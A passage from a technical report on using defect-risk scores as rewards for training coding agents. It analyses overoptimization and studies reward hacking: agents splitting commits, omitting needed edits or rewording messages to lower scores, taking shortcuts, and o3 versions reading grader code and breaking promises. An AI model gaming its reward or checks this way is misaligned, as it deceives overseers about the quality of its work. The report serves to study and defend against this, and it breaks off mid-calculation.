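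Other companies have built similar tools. Yan and colleagues mention CRANE, which Microsoft used to analyze the risk of changes to Windows, and CLEVER, which Ubisoft applied to 12 projects. CLEVER first flags a risky change, then looks for similar code to suggest a fix. Kurup and colleagues built a model for Prime Video to flag risky changes for human review, but so far they have tested it only on past data. They plan to run it alongside real deployments without affecting them, and then to run randomized tests.

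Developers may also ignore the predictions. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis et al., 2013) describes a trial at Google in which the code-review tool marked files that an algorithm had rated as prone to bugs. The team found no identifiable change in how developers behaved. Developers who ignore a prediction get little benefit from it but also have no reason to game it, whereas a coding agent trained on a risk score could not ignore it.

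## Can a risk score be the reward for a coding agent?

No published training run appears to have used a JIT defect predictor as a coding agent's reward, though a company could have tried it privately. Masud and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 on rewards for software tasks. The rewards they describe come from test and compiler results, similarity to a reference answer, retrieval quality, code coverage and learned preferences. They discuss no system that uses a defect-prediction score, and none seems to have been published in 2026.

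Two projects use related ideas for other purposes. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) uses an observation from JIT research, that frequently changed files tend to contain defects, to help an agent find the bug it has to fix. *What to Cut Predicting Unnecessary Methods in Agentic Code Generation* (2026) proposes a JIT model for agent-written code, but it predicts which methods reviewers will delete. The evidence on risk scores as rewards is therefore indirect.

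### What current rewards measure

Tests are still the standard reward. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that also gives some reward to failed attempts, for example when they find the right files.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoided running tests during training. It collected merged GitHub pull requests and gave a language model the issue and the relevant files from each. The reward was −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the text of the model's patch was to the patch the developers had merged. The trained model solved 41.0% of the 500 real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, though it generated 500 patches per problem and used tests to help choose among them.

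Similarity to a human patch can be measured immediately but is a crude measure of correctness. If the merged billing code divided by `max(left, 1)`, a patch identical except for dividing by `left` would get nearly full reward and still crash when `left` is 0. A correct patch with a different structure could get much less reward.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, came closer to a risk score. They collected attempts by coding agents at real programming tasks, ran the tests, and trained a language model to output YES for attempts that had passed and NO for the rest. The model's score is the probability of YES relative to NO, much as Meta's iDiffLlama computes risk from the probabilities of 1 and 0. Their best reward combined this score with the test result:

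```
tests pass:            1 + score
attempt unfinished: −0.5 + score
otherwise:             0 + score
```

The score lies between 0 and 1, so a failed attempt can never get a higher reward than a successful one. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent trained on this reward solved 54.8% of the problems, while one trained on tests alone solved 51.8%. The table gives the percentage solved on four other benchmarks.

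| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests plus learned score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned score only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A worse learned score | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The second row is the best evidence for rewarding an agent with a prediction. The agent did about as well without any test results in its reward as one trained on tests. The scoring model had an AUC of only 0.75 to 0.78, depending on which agent's attempts it scored. The best JIT models reach about 0.81 on human commits.

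That comparison makes the JIT models look better than they are. Shum and colleagues trained their scorer on attempts by agents like the one it would later reward, and they could label a new attempt by running its tests. They needed many labels, since the calibration error was 48% with 500 training examples and 7% with 100,000. Their scorer also takes the whole attempt as input, including the commands the agent ran, whereas a JIT model takes only the finished commit. The reinforcement learning lasted only about 100 steps, and the benchmarks measured success by tests, so they would not have revealed defects that surface months later.

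The last row shows that a scorer can be good at picking the best of many attempts and still fail as a training reward. In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues compared two scorers that improved results by similar amounts when used to pick the best attempt, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. The first had an AUC of 0.764 and a calibration error of 7.7%, and training on it went smoothly. The second had an AUC of 0.669 and a calibration error of 21%, and training on it collapsed. Because the scorers differed in both AUC and calibration, the experiment can't show which difference caused the collapse. DeepJIT's calibration error was above 30% before Shahini and colleagues corrected it.

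### A test reward minus a risk penalty

The simplest way to use a risk score is to subtract it from the test reward:

```
R = T − w·s
```

T is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 if they don't, s is the risk score, and w is a positive weight that the designers choose.

The T term is essential because an agent rewarded only for low risk would learn to do nothing. An empty commit can't introduce a defect, so an accurate model would score it near zero. LApredict, which counts only added lines, would also give its lowest score to a commit that deleted the whole billing module.

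If w is below 1, a successful attempt always gets a higher reward than a failed one, but the penalty can still discourage the agent from trying. Suppose an attempt has a chance p of passing the tests and a risk score of 0.30, and doing nothing scores 0. The average reward for trying is then p − 0.30w. With w at 0.5, the agent gets a higher average reward by giving up on any task it has less than a 15% chance of solving, and those are the tasks it has most to learn from.

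Masud and colleagues advise against weighted sums in which a proxy can make up for failed tests. They recommend gating, which here means applying the risk score only to attempts that pass:

```
R = T·(1 − w·s)
```

A failed attempt now earns 0 whatever its score, so giving up has no advantage.

Even with gating, a risk score can favor the worse fix. Suppose customers of the online magazine report wrong refunds on subscriptions they paid for in euros, and two attempts at a fix pass the visible tests. An 80-line repair that handles every currency gets a risk score of 0.30, while a five-line special case for euros gets 0.08. If the special case is used, a customer who paid in yen cancels months later and gets the wrong refund.

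| Weight w | Reward for the 80-line repair | Reward for the special case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.960 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.920 |

The special case earns 0.22w more, so every positive weight favors it. The two formulas give the same rewards here because both patches pass.

Choosing a small weight may not help either. Wei and colleagues used a common training method that generates a group of attempts at each task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With w at 0.1, each patch's reward differs from the average by 0.011, which is also the standard deviation, so the special case gets +1 and the repair gets −1 after the division. With w at 1, the differences and the standard deviation are both ten times larger, so the result is the same. A method that skips the division would preserve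 the effect of the weight.

The weight does matter in groups where some attempts pass and others fail, because the difference in T is then much larger than the difference in risk. But these groups become rarer as the agent improves. Wei and colleagues used 16 attempts per task. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of passing, all 16 pass in 19% of groups, and at 99% this rises to 85%. With a test reward alone, the agent would learn nothing from groups where every attempt passes, since all attempts earn the same reward. Adding a risk penalty makes what it learns from them depend entirely on the risk score.

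A preference for low scores can be useful, because a short patch is often better than a long one. If both patches had handled every currency, the shorter one would have been easier to maintain. The reward would help if the lower-scoring of two passing patches were usually the sounder one. It might help even with frequent errors, since Yao and colleagues' agent learned from mid-attempt grades that were often wrong.

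Nobody seems to have measured whether a JIT model's risk score favors patches that special-case the visible tests. Defect labels can't show this, because a team merges at most one attempt at a task and the others never get a label. An easier test would be to generate many patches for each task, keep those that pass the visible tests, and compare the risk scores of those that pass and fail a larger set of hidden tests. This would miss defects that no test covers.

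### Which inputs can the agent change?

An agent can change some of the 14 standard metrics much more easily than others.

| Metrics | What determines them |
|---|---|
| Lines added and deleted; number of files, directories and subsystems; entropy | How much the agent writes and where |
| FIX | The wording of the commit message |
| Earlier length of the files, number of past developers, age, number of past commits | The files' history, once the agent has chosen which files to edit |
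| Experience in the subsystem | The author's record, once the agent has chosen which subsystems to edit |
| Experience and recent experience | The author's record |

When training compares attempts at the same task, the fixed metrics have no influence on what the agent learns. This follows from the formulas and is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose that all attempts edit the same files under the same author name and pass the tests, and that the penalty uses the regression's sum z, before the model converts it into a score. For attempt i, let c be the total of the fixed terms and gᵢ the total of the terms the agent controls:

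```
zᵢ = c + gᵢ
Rᵢ = 1 − w·zᵢ
(Rᵢ − mean R) / sd(R) = −(gᵢ − mean g) / sd(g)
```

Both c and w have disappeared from the last line. If some attempts fail, w stays in the formula but c still cancels.

The fixed terms cancel only approximately if the penalty uses the score s. The scores of 0.30 and 0.08 in the refund example correspond to z values of −0.85 and −2.44. If having a less experienced author added 0.5 to both z values, the scores would rise to 0.41 and 0.13. The difference in z would still be 1.59, but the difference in score would grow from 0.22 to 0.29. The fixed terms can therefore change the size of the penalty but not which attempt it favors.

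In a random forest, the effect of one metric can depend on the others. Lines added might raise the score more in a file with many past defects, so the fixed metrics could affect how strongly the model penalizes long patches. Models that take text as input give even more control to the agent, which writes the code, the title and the test plan.

Much of a JIT model's accuracy can come from inputs that are fixed before the agent starts its task. In Meta's regressions, the strongest predictor was whether a file had been part of an earlier incident. That helps to decide which commits need review, but it can't help rank attempts that edit the same file. The inputs that differ between those attempts are mostly size, spread and wording, and size already accounts for most of JIT models' performance. A published AUC is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would rank attempts at one task.

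An agent could still influence the history metrics through its choice of which files to edit. If the model treats files with many past developers as risky, the agent could put new code in a new file even when the code would fit better in an existing one.

### Does a risk score qualify as a surrogate?

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates in clinical trials. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Under the last condition, once doctors know a patient's surrogate value, they can't predict the outcome any better by also knowing which treatment the patient received.

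For a coding agent, the treatment is a round of training. Let Z record whether a commit comes from the agent before or after that round, and let y be 1 if the commit is defect-inducing:

```
P(y = 1 | s, Z) = P(y = 1 | s)
```

Among commits with the same risk score, the old agent's and the new agent's must be equally likely to introduce a defect.

A single early measure rarely meets this condition. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang therefore proposed combining several into a surrogate index, the long-term outcome predicted from all the early measures using past data. The difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups estimates the long-term effect. A calibrated risk score is an index of this kind, with the commit's metrics or text as the early measures.

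For example, suppose the 100 commits from the start of this report came from an agent before training, with 20 defect-inducing commits among them. After training, the agent's next 100 commits include 10 that score 0.3 and 90 that score 0.1. In the old data, 20% of commits scoring 0.3 and 5% of those scoring 0.1 introduced defects. The index therefore predicts 10 × 0.20 + 90 × 0.05 = 6.5 defect-inducing commits, down from 20.

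If the agent had only learned to write shorter patches and avoid the word "fix", there might still be 20 defective commits. At most 10 of them could be among the commits that score 0.3, so at least 10 would be among the 90 that score 0.1, making the defect rate in that group at least 11% instead of 5%. The designers would discover this only when the labels arrived months later.

The index gives the right answer under three conditions, and a risk score clearly meets only one of them. That condition is a fair comparison between treated and untreated groups, which is easy to arrange by assigning tasks at random to the old and new agents.

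The early measures must also capture every way the treatment affects the outcome. The standard metrics don't, because they are the same for the faulty and corrected versions of the billing commit. Training could therefore make an agent more or less careful about such details without changing any metric. Models that take code as input could in principle detect the difference, but those that Nam and colleagues tested scored about the same when the direction of an edit was reversed.

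Finally, the relation between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in the past data as in the new group. Here the past data come from people who mostly weren't trying to lower a risk score, while the new group is an agent trained to lower it.

Adding measurements from after the merge would make the index more credible. In Brackets and Camel, two of the projects Cabral and colleagues studied, developers fixed a quarter of the known defects within two days. A reward calculated two days after the merge could therefore include early crash reports and reverts, which are direct evidence of how the code behaves. It would still miss most defects and arrive too late for an agent updated as often as Composer.

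### Would the score work on agent-written commits?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a defect predictor trained on human commits stays accurate on commits by coding agents. The need for such a study is growing. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of JIT prediction for security flaws, reports that GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026. It links the growth to coding agents.

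In the closest test, *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used information available at submission, such as patch size and description length, to predict whether a team would merge a pull request, rather than whether it would cause a defect. The best models had an F1 above 0.95. The study evaluated human and agent pull requests both together and separately, but the separate evaluations trained and tested models within the same group. It therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on people's work carries over to an agent's. Acceptance is also a reviewer's decision, which may come long before anyone finds a defect.

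The evidence is better on whether agents' commits have different inputs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared commits by agents and people in the same projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same repositories and periods. The first two rows below come from the first study, and the last two from the second.

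| Input | Agents compared with people | Likely effect on a size-based or metric-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per commit | OpenHands: median of 52, against 28 | Higher |
| Share of commits with bug-fix words | Claude Code: 55%, against 42%; Aider: 38%, against 30% | Higher where FIX raises the score |
| Lines changed per pull request | Claude and Devin: more; Copilot: fewer | Higher for Claude and Devin, lower for Copilot |
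| Files changed per pull request | Claude: more; Copilot: fewer | Higher for Claude, lower for Copilot |

With the illustrative coefficient used earlier for lines added, going from 28 to 52 lines raises the odds of a defect by 27%. The comparison is rough because it used only 41 OpenHands commits and 58 human ones. But agents clearly differ from one another, so a correction for one might make the scores worse for another.

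The differences would be harmless if defect rates varied in the same way. In the pull-request study, agents' work was slightly less likely than people's to contain a commit that SZZ blamed for a later bug. The difference was statistically significant in only one of four development periods, and negligible in size even there. Khosravani and Mockus used a cruder version of SZZ that blames the last commit to a file before a human bug fix. This version blamed Claude Code's commits only a third as often as expected from their share of all commits.

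These results probably make the agents look safer than they are. The agents' pull requests were most often for documentation, dependencies and tests, which is fairly safe work. Many of the commits were also recent, and defects often take months to surface. Claude Code's earliest commits in the October 2025 data were from March of that year.

SZZ may also be worse at tracing agents' defects than people's. Tambon and colleagues, cited in the pull-request study, examined 333 bugs in code written by earlier language models and found that missing corner cases were one of the two most common kinds. The natural fix is to add a check, which SZZ can't trace back to the change that caused the bug. If current agents make the same kind of mistake, their defective changes would often be labeled clean.

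Other studies disagree about how well agents' code lasts. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) followed code in 156 open-source repositories and found that code from Codex and from pair-programming tools such as Cursor was substantially more stable than human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller and more localized but needed more follow-up changes. Not every follow-up change is a repair, but the second result is more worrying for a risk score because small, localized commits get low scores.

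*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found a similar mismatch in isolated pieces of code. The AI-generated code was shorter on average but contained security vulnerabilities more often. A model that relied on size would have rated it as safer. The study used language models that are now old, so it is better evidence that size can mislead than that current agents write vulnerable code.

### Whose experience counts?

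Three of the 14 metrics count the author's earlier commits, so their values depend on whom a tool records as the author. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports that Copilot and Cursor commit under their own names, while Claude is listed as a co-author. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Codex commits under the developer's own login, and fewer than 2% of its commits carry any marker. Aider adds a suffix to the developer's name.

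If a script computed the metrics from these names, Codex would inherit the developer's whole record, and each of its commits would add to that record. Copilot would start from zero in every project, and it averaged only about 13 commits per project in Khosravani and Mockus's data. A veteran developer who started using Aider could look like a beginner, unless the script recognized both names as the same person.

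Cleaning up the names would be difficult. Searching for Claude Code's bot account found only 3.3% of the commits that Khosravani and Mockus could attribute to Claude Code by combining several methods. A commit can also have more than one author. *Agent or Human?* (2026) notes that agent commits in practice mix generated code with edited and human-written code.

Even a correct commit count would mean something different for an agent. A person who has made 150 commits to a project has usually learned how it works, but an agent may keep no memory between tasks, and its maker can replace the underlying model while the count keeps rising. The count also grows faster if the agent splits its work into smaller commits.

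The choice of author name matters little during training, because it is the same for every attempt at a task and its effect cancels out. It does matter when a team uses the score to decide what to merge. In the illustrative regression, the billing commit scored 0.31 under a developer with 150 earlier commits. The same code would score 0.43 under a new bot account and 0.23 under a bot account with 10,000 commits, so a team that merged anything below 0.30 without review would skip review only in the last case.

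## What would training hard against a risk score produce, and what limits the damage?

An agent trained hard against a risk score would probably keep lowering the score long after it had stopped preventing defects. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, so this prediction is based on results with other learned rewards and on how the scores are calculated. Several remedies exist, but most block only one way of gaming the score.

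### The true reward rises, then falls

Overoptimization means training against a proxy reward past the point where the true objective stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against a small model and scored the results with the large one.

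They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With both, the true reward first rose and then fell. They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original. This is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward R followed these formulas:

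```
best-of-n:               R = d(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning:  R = d(α − β·ln d)
```

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For a given α, a larger β makes the true reward peak sooner. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Under best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to its starting value at d = 4. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of d² = 4 nats. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, this means picking the best of about 150 answers. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a team that watched only the proxy would miss the decline in true reward.

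Proxies trained on more data gave higher true rewards and less overoptimization. Random error in the proxy can't easily explain why the true reward falls under heavy optimization. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would yield less true reward than the scores indicated, but on average would never reduce it. The error in a risk score is more worrying because SZZ mislabels some kinds of commit much more often than others.

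Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. The formula closely fit their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the achievable gain by at most 41%. Their labels came from the true reward, at worst with random noise added, so the achievable gain for a score trained on SZZ labels is probably lower.

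### The same failure in coding agents

Shum and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they used learned scorers to choose among up to 32 attempts at a programming problem. When the scorers were trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples, choosing from more attempts could lower the share of problems solved. A bigger pool is more likely to contain a bad attempt with a mistakenly high score, and one such attempt is enough to make the selection wrong.

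In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a coding agent on test results and checked whether it solved problems legitimately or took shortcuts, such as finding the published solution. In a run without monitoring, the agent kept passing tests, but its legitimate solutions fell sharply late in training. By the end, it solved 40.2% of problems legitimately and another 28.6% by shortcuts, averaged over three benchmarks. When the team penalized suspicious behavior during training, the agent solved 60.5% legitimately and 0.6% by shortcuts.

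In a second result from the Qwen Team, the reward was closer to a risk score. AI judges scored web pages by looking at source code and screenshots, and the agent learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. A judge that opened the page in a browser and operated it didn't have this problem. JIT models also score code without running it, though most of them would push an agent towards shorter code.

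Overoptimization doesn't happen in every run. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a proxy reward and used the true reward only for evaluation. When models began exploiting the proxy, their legitimate performance worsened, and some abandoned correct solutions for exploits. But Llama 3.1 8B never learned to exploit the proxy, even after the researchers primed it with examples.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that before hacking becomes frequent, models first get better at judging whether their own answers are correct, then get better at predicting what the proxy will reward, and then start to reason about exploits. Blocking one exploit led them to look for others. Training on the true reward suppressed the hacking, but it quickly resumed when training switched back to the proxy.

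More training can also make a model favor what its grader rewards over what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

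| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. In up to a third of samples on some tests, these o3 versions also searched for or read the grader's code. An agent that does this might work out how a risk model behaves much faster than by trial and error, so it shouldn't have access to the risk model's code or weights.

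### What would spread through the agent's commits

An agent can drift towards low scores without reasoning about them at all. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off the output, one training update changes its average level by:

```
change in trait = Cov(ω, trait)
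```

Here ω is the probability of an output after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose 40% of an agent's patches leave out a guard against empty input. These patches are slightly shorter, so they score slightly better, and an update makes each 10% more likely (ω = 1.1). The share without a guard rises to 44%, although the reward has no term for guards.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with a user's hint in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Even so, the covariances closely accounted for changes in how much wrong hints swayed the model.

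A team could use the same idea before training by scoring many attempts at each task and looking for traits that go with low scores. No such study of a JIT model seems to exist, so the first two columns below are predictions based on the models' inputs. The third column gives the closest available measurement.

| Predicted effect | Why the score falls | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller commits | Fewer lines and files | Code grew longer under a judge that favored length |
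| Split commits | Each part is small | More diffs ended below the threshold in Meta's trial, for unknown reasons |
| Avoided files | The remaining files have safer histories | None |
| Reworded messages | No "fix" or "bug" for a script to find | None |
| Needed but risky edits left out | Code the agent doesn't write adds no risk | Cursor's Composer put off risky edits by asking questions |

Smaller commits may be a real improvement, and avoiding a fragile file is sometimes wise. Leaving out needed edits is the most harmful item on the list. Suppose the billing code's `full_months` function miscounts leap years and five other functions call it. The right repair changes `full_months`, which has a long history of defects. An agent could instead adjust the result in the one caller that the bug report mentions. The other four callers would stay wrong, and when somebody later fixed them, SZZ would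 trace the bug to the commits that introduced the old code and the agent's commit would still be labeled clean.

### One commit or six

Splitting is the easiest of these effects to calculate. Take an illustrative score whose log-odds are −3.5 + 0.5 ln(lines) + 0.4 ln(files). An agent has written 300 lines in six files, and it can submit them as one commit or as six commits of 50 lines in one file each:

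```
one commit:   −3.5 + 0.5·ln 300 + 0.4·ln 6 =  0.07   score 0.52
each of six:  −3.5 + 0.5·ln 50  + 0.4·ln 1 = −1.54   score 0.18
```

If the reward uses the average score per commit, splitting cuts the penalty by two thirds. A team that reviews every commit scoring above 0.30 would have reviewed the single commit but none of the six, although the code base ends up with the same 300 lines either way. Taken as probabilities, the six scores imply more risk than the single score. If the defects are independent, the chance that at least one of the six commits is defective is 1 − (1 − 0.176)⁶, or 0.69. They probably aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can cause defects in all six, and that would lower the figure.

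The model's predictions are inconsistent because it learned from commits that people had divided up for their own reasons. A 50-line commit in the training data was usually a small job, whereas a 50-line commit here is a sixth of a large job.

Perfect labels wouldn't solve this, because any measure counted per commit, including the true defect rate, improves when an agent splits its work. If the 300 lines contain one defect, the split lowers the share of defective commits from 100% to 17%.

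### Has lowering the predicted risk ever reduced defects?

Some researchers have built tools that recommend how to change code so that a model rates it as less risky. These tools are the closest thing to an agent that optimizes the score, and the researchers could in principle have checked whether defects fell.

*Defect Reduction Planning (using TimeLIME)* (Peng and Menzies, 2020) builds on LIME, a method that varies the inputs around one prediction to see which of them matter. TimeLIME uses LIME's results to plan changes to a file, such as bringing its length or number of dependencies into a safer range. It recommends changes to at most five of 20 code metrics, chosen because they had changed most between earlier releases. Peng and Menzies tested the plans on nine sequences of three releases from Java projects. In each sequence, they trained on the first release, made plans for files with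 known bugs in the second, and compared the plans with what developers had done by the third.

The plans overlapped with the actual changes by a median of 80%. But an untouched file would overlap by at least 75%, because a metric counts as a match if the plan leaves it alone and its value stays the same.

Known bugs in the files Peng and Menzies followed fell from 2,766 to 1,876 over the nine trials, but the plans can't have caused the drop because the developers had never seen them. The files were also chosen for having bugs, and such files tend to have fewer in the next release whatever anyone does. In log4j, bugs rose from 83 to 120. Peng and Menzies describe their test as a historical observation, not a causal claim.

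*Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning* (Oueslati, Laberge and colleagues, 2024) extended this to commits. Its tool, CounterACT, finds pairs of rules that differ in one condition, such as "complex and many dependencies, so buggy" and "complex and few dependencies, so not buggy", and recommends changing that condition, in this case by reducing dependencies. In five projects, the median overlap between its plans and later changes was 74% to 94%, compared with 18% to 45% for TimeLIME.

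They also report an average "improvement score" of 91% for plans at the release level. This score is the plans' average overlap, weighted by each file's drop in bugs. A planner that always overlapped by 95% would score 95% even if its plans had nothing to do with bugs. Oueslati and colleagues say that the result doesn't prove that CounterACT fixed more bugs, and that proving this would take a study in which developers follow the plans.

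The researchers did run one small experiment with real edits. CodeLlama, a language model, tried to repair 40 known bugs in Kafka. With CounterACT's plans in the prompt, 28 of the repairs passed the tests, compared with 14 without. The plans evidently contained useful hints. One called for an extra parameter, and the correct repair added one. But people had already found these bugs, and the researchers had already picked out the methods containing them, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that lowers the risk score of new code introduces fewer bugs.

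SQAPlanner, a related tool, also turns predictions into rules for developers. In a survey of practitioners that Oueslati and colleagues cite, 52% to 80% considered such rule-based plans useful. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) likewise asked users about its explanations, which describe how a code change would have to differ to alter a model's judgment, but neither result concerns defects.

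The advice may not reflect how the model works. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) calculated exactly how much each input mattered in JIT models for OpenStack and Qt, and compared this with estimates from LIME and a similar method, SHAP. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, agreement ranged from −0.13 to 0.05. A developer who followed such advice might change something the model barely used. An agent in training wouldn't have this problem, because it gets the actual score for every attempt.

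There is no evidence that editing code to lower its predicted risk reduces defects, but there is good evidence that edits can change a model's output without changing what the program does. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) changed neural networks' predictions by applying sequences of harmless edits to programs, in one case by adding print statements for logging. Training the networks on such examples made them considerably more robust. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) found that a plain version of this training usually helped by less than 0.5%, while its own version, which kept the altered code valid, reduced the loss from such edits by 3.6% for CodeBERT. These models did other tasks, such as code search, but JIT researchers also use CodeBERT.

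A team can test its risk model for exploits before training starts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested automatic answer checkers by generating tricky wrong answers and comparing each checker's verdict with a stricter checker's. A risk model has no stricter version to compare with, but the team can check, for example, that renaming a variable doesn't change the score and that deleting a needed null check raises it. The models that Nam and colleagues tested would probably fail the null-check test. These tests take little effort, but they catch only the exploits that someone thinks of.

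### Scoring whole tasks and removing size

The direct fix for splitting is to score everything the agent did for one task as a single change. In the example, the score is then 0.52 however the agent divides the work. Adding up the six scores would be worse, because the total would be 1.06 and the agent would learn to bundle its work into large commits that are hard to review.

So far, only arithmetic supports task-level scoring. JIT models learn from single commits, so they may score a combined change of 2,000 lines inaccurately. To fix this, the team would have to group old commits by issue or pull request and retrain the model on the groups. The agent could still lower its risk score by doing less of the task.

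The team could go further and remove size effects, either by dropping the size metrics or by subtracting the average score of past commits of the same size, so that an agent gains nothing by writing less. But size carries most of the information in many JIT models. Without it, the illustrative score above would be the same for every commit.

The results with text are also discouraging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) added a correction for answer length to a method that trains on human preferences without a separate reward model. The correction didn't fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. This may be because an agent that is blocked from exploiting length can exploit the next easiest feature instead.

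### Ensembles and limits on drift

An ensemble scores each commit with several models and uses the average or the worst result. If the models make different mistakes, an agent has to find commits that all of them score wrongly. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or deliberately pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the idea by training against a set of plausible rewards that are all sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

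Ensembles don't correct mistakes that all their models share. Five models trained on the same SZZ labels would all learn that code with a missing guard is usually clean. Using the worst of the models' scores also produces more false alarms. If each of three models wrongly flags 15% of clean commits, independently of the others, 39% of clean commits get at least one flag.

Another common remedy is to limit how far the policy can move from where it started, usually with a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward as the policy drifts. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy drifted less, but the true reward was no higher for a given amount of drift. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the limit in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data.

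A drift limit of about ln M, where M is the number of training examples, may be far too generous for a risk score, because the obvious exploits need little drift. If an agent already omits the word "fix" from half of its messages, always omitting it takes ln 2, or 0.7 nats, of drift. If it splits one task in ten, always splitting takes ln 10, or 2.3 nats. With 10,000 training examples, the limit would be about 9.2 nats, which would allow both exploits and leave room for more. A tighter limit would stop them but would also stop the agent from learning much that is useful.

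### Using the score only as a threshold

A team can also leave the score out of the reward and use it only to decide which commits need review. Training then never pushes the agent to lower the score. Meta's RADAR works roughly like this and also uses each source's record of incidents and reverts. This remedy has the most practical experience behind it, although RADAR's low incident rates come from a non-randomized comparison.

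A threshold can still select for faulty patches with low risk scores if the agent can retry. Suppose each rewrite of a faulty patch independently has a 10% chance of passing. After ten rewrites, the chance that at least one has passed is about 65%. Training a later model on the commits that passed creates the same selection effect. The team should therefore hide the score from the agent, count repeated submissions, and avoid selecting training examples by whether they passed.

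A weaker version puts the threshold inside the reward, with a fixed penalty for scores above 0.30 and none below. The agent then gains nothing by lowering a score from 0.18 to 0.05, but it still gains by splitting a commit that scores 0.52 into commits that each score below 0.30.

Some teams will want to use a soft score to separate attempts that all pass the tests. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent compare its own attempts at the same task and turned its preferences into an extra reward too small to lift a failed attempt above a successful one. This improved results on two benchmarks. But a risk score bounded this way would have the same weakness as gating, since the bound gives no protection among passing attempts.

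### Retraining on the agent's own commits

If an agent's commits differ from the ones the model learned from, it makes sense to retrain the model on them, although *IRJIT* (2022) notes that retraining from scratch can take substantial resources. The Qwen Team reviewed recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut throughout training and updated its monitor accordingly. It concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves.

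Their reviewers could see a shortcut as soon as the agent took it. Defect labels arrive much later, and by then the agent may have switched to another exploit.

Retraining can also make the problem worse. If the agent has learned to leave out guards, SZZ will label most of the faulty commits clean, and the retrained model will give code without guards even lower risk scores.

### Auditing the commits that score well

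The remaining remedy is to measure the damage directly. The team draws a random sample of low-scoring commits and has people inspect them thoroughly, with extra tests and without seeing the score. Because the sample is random, the agent can't learn which commits will escape inspection.

Suppose an agent merges 10,000 commits in a month and 8,000 of them score below 0.10, with an average of 0.05 after calibration. If the score were right, about 400 of the 8,000 would be defective. Inspectors examine 400 at random and judge 48 to be defective:

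```
observed rate   = 48 / 400 = 12%
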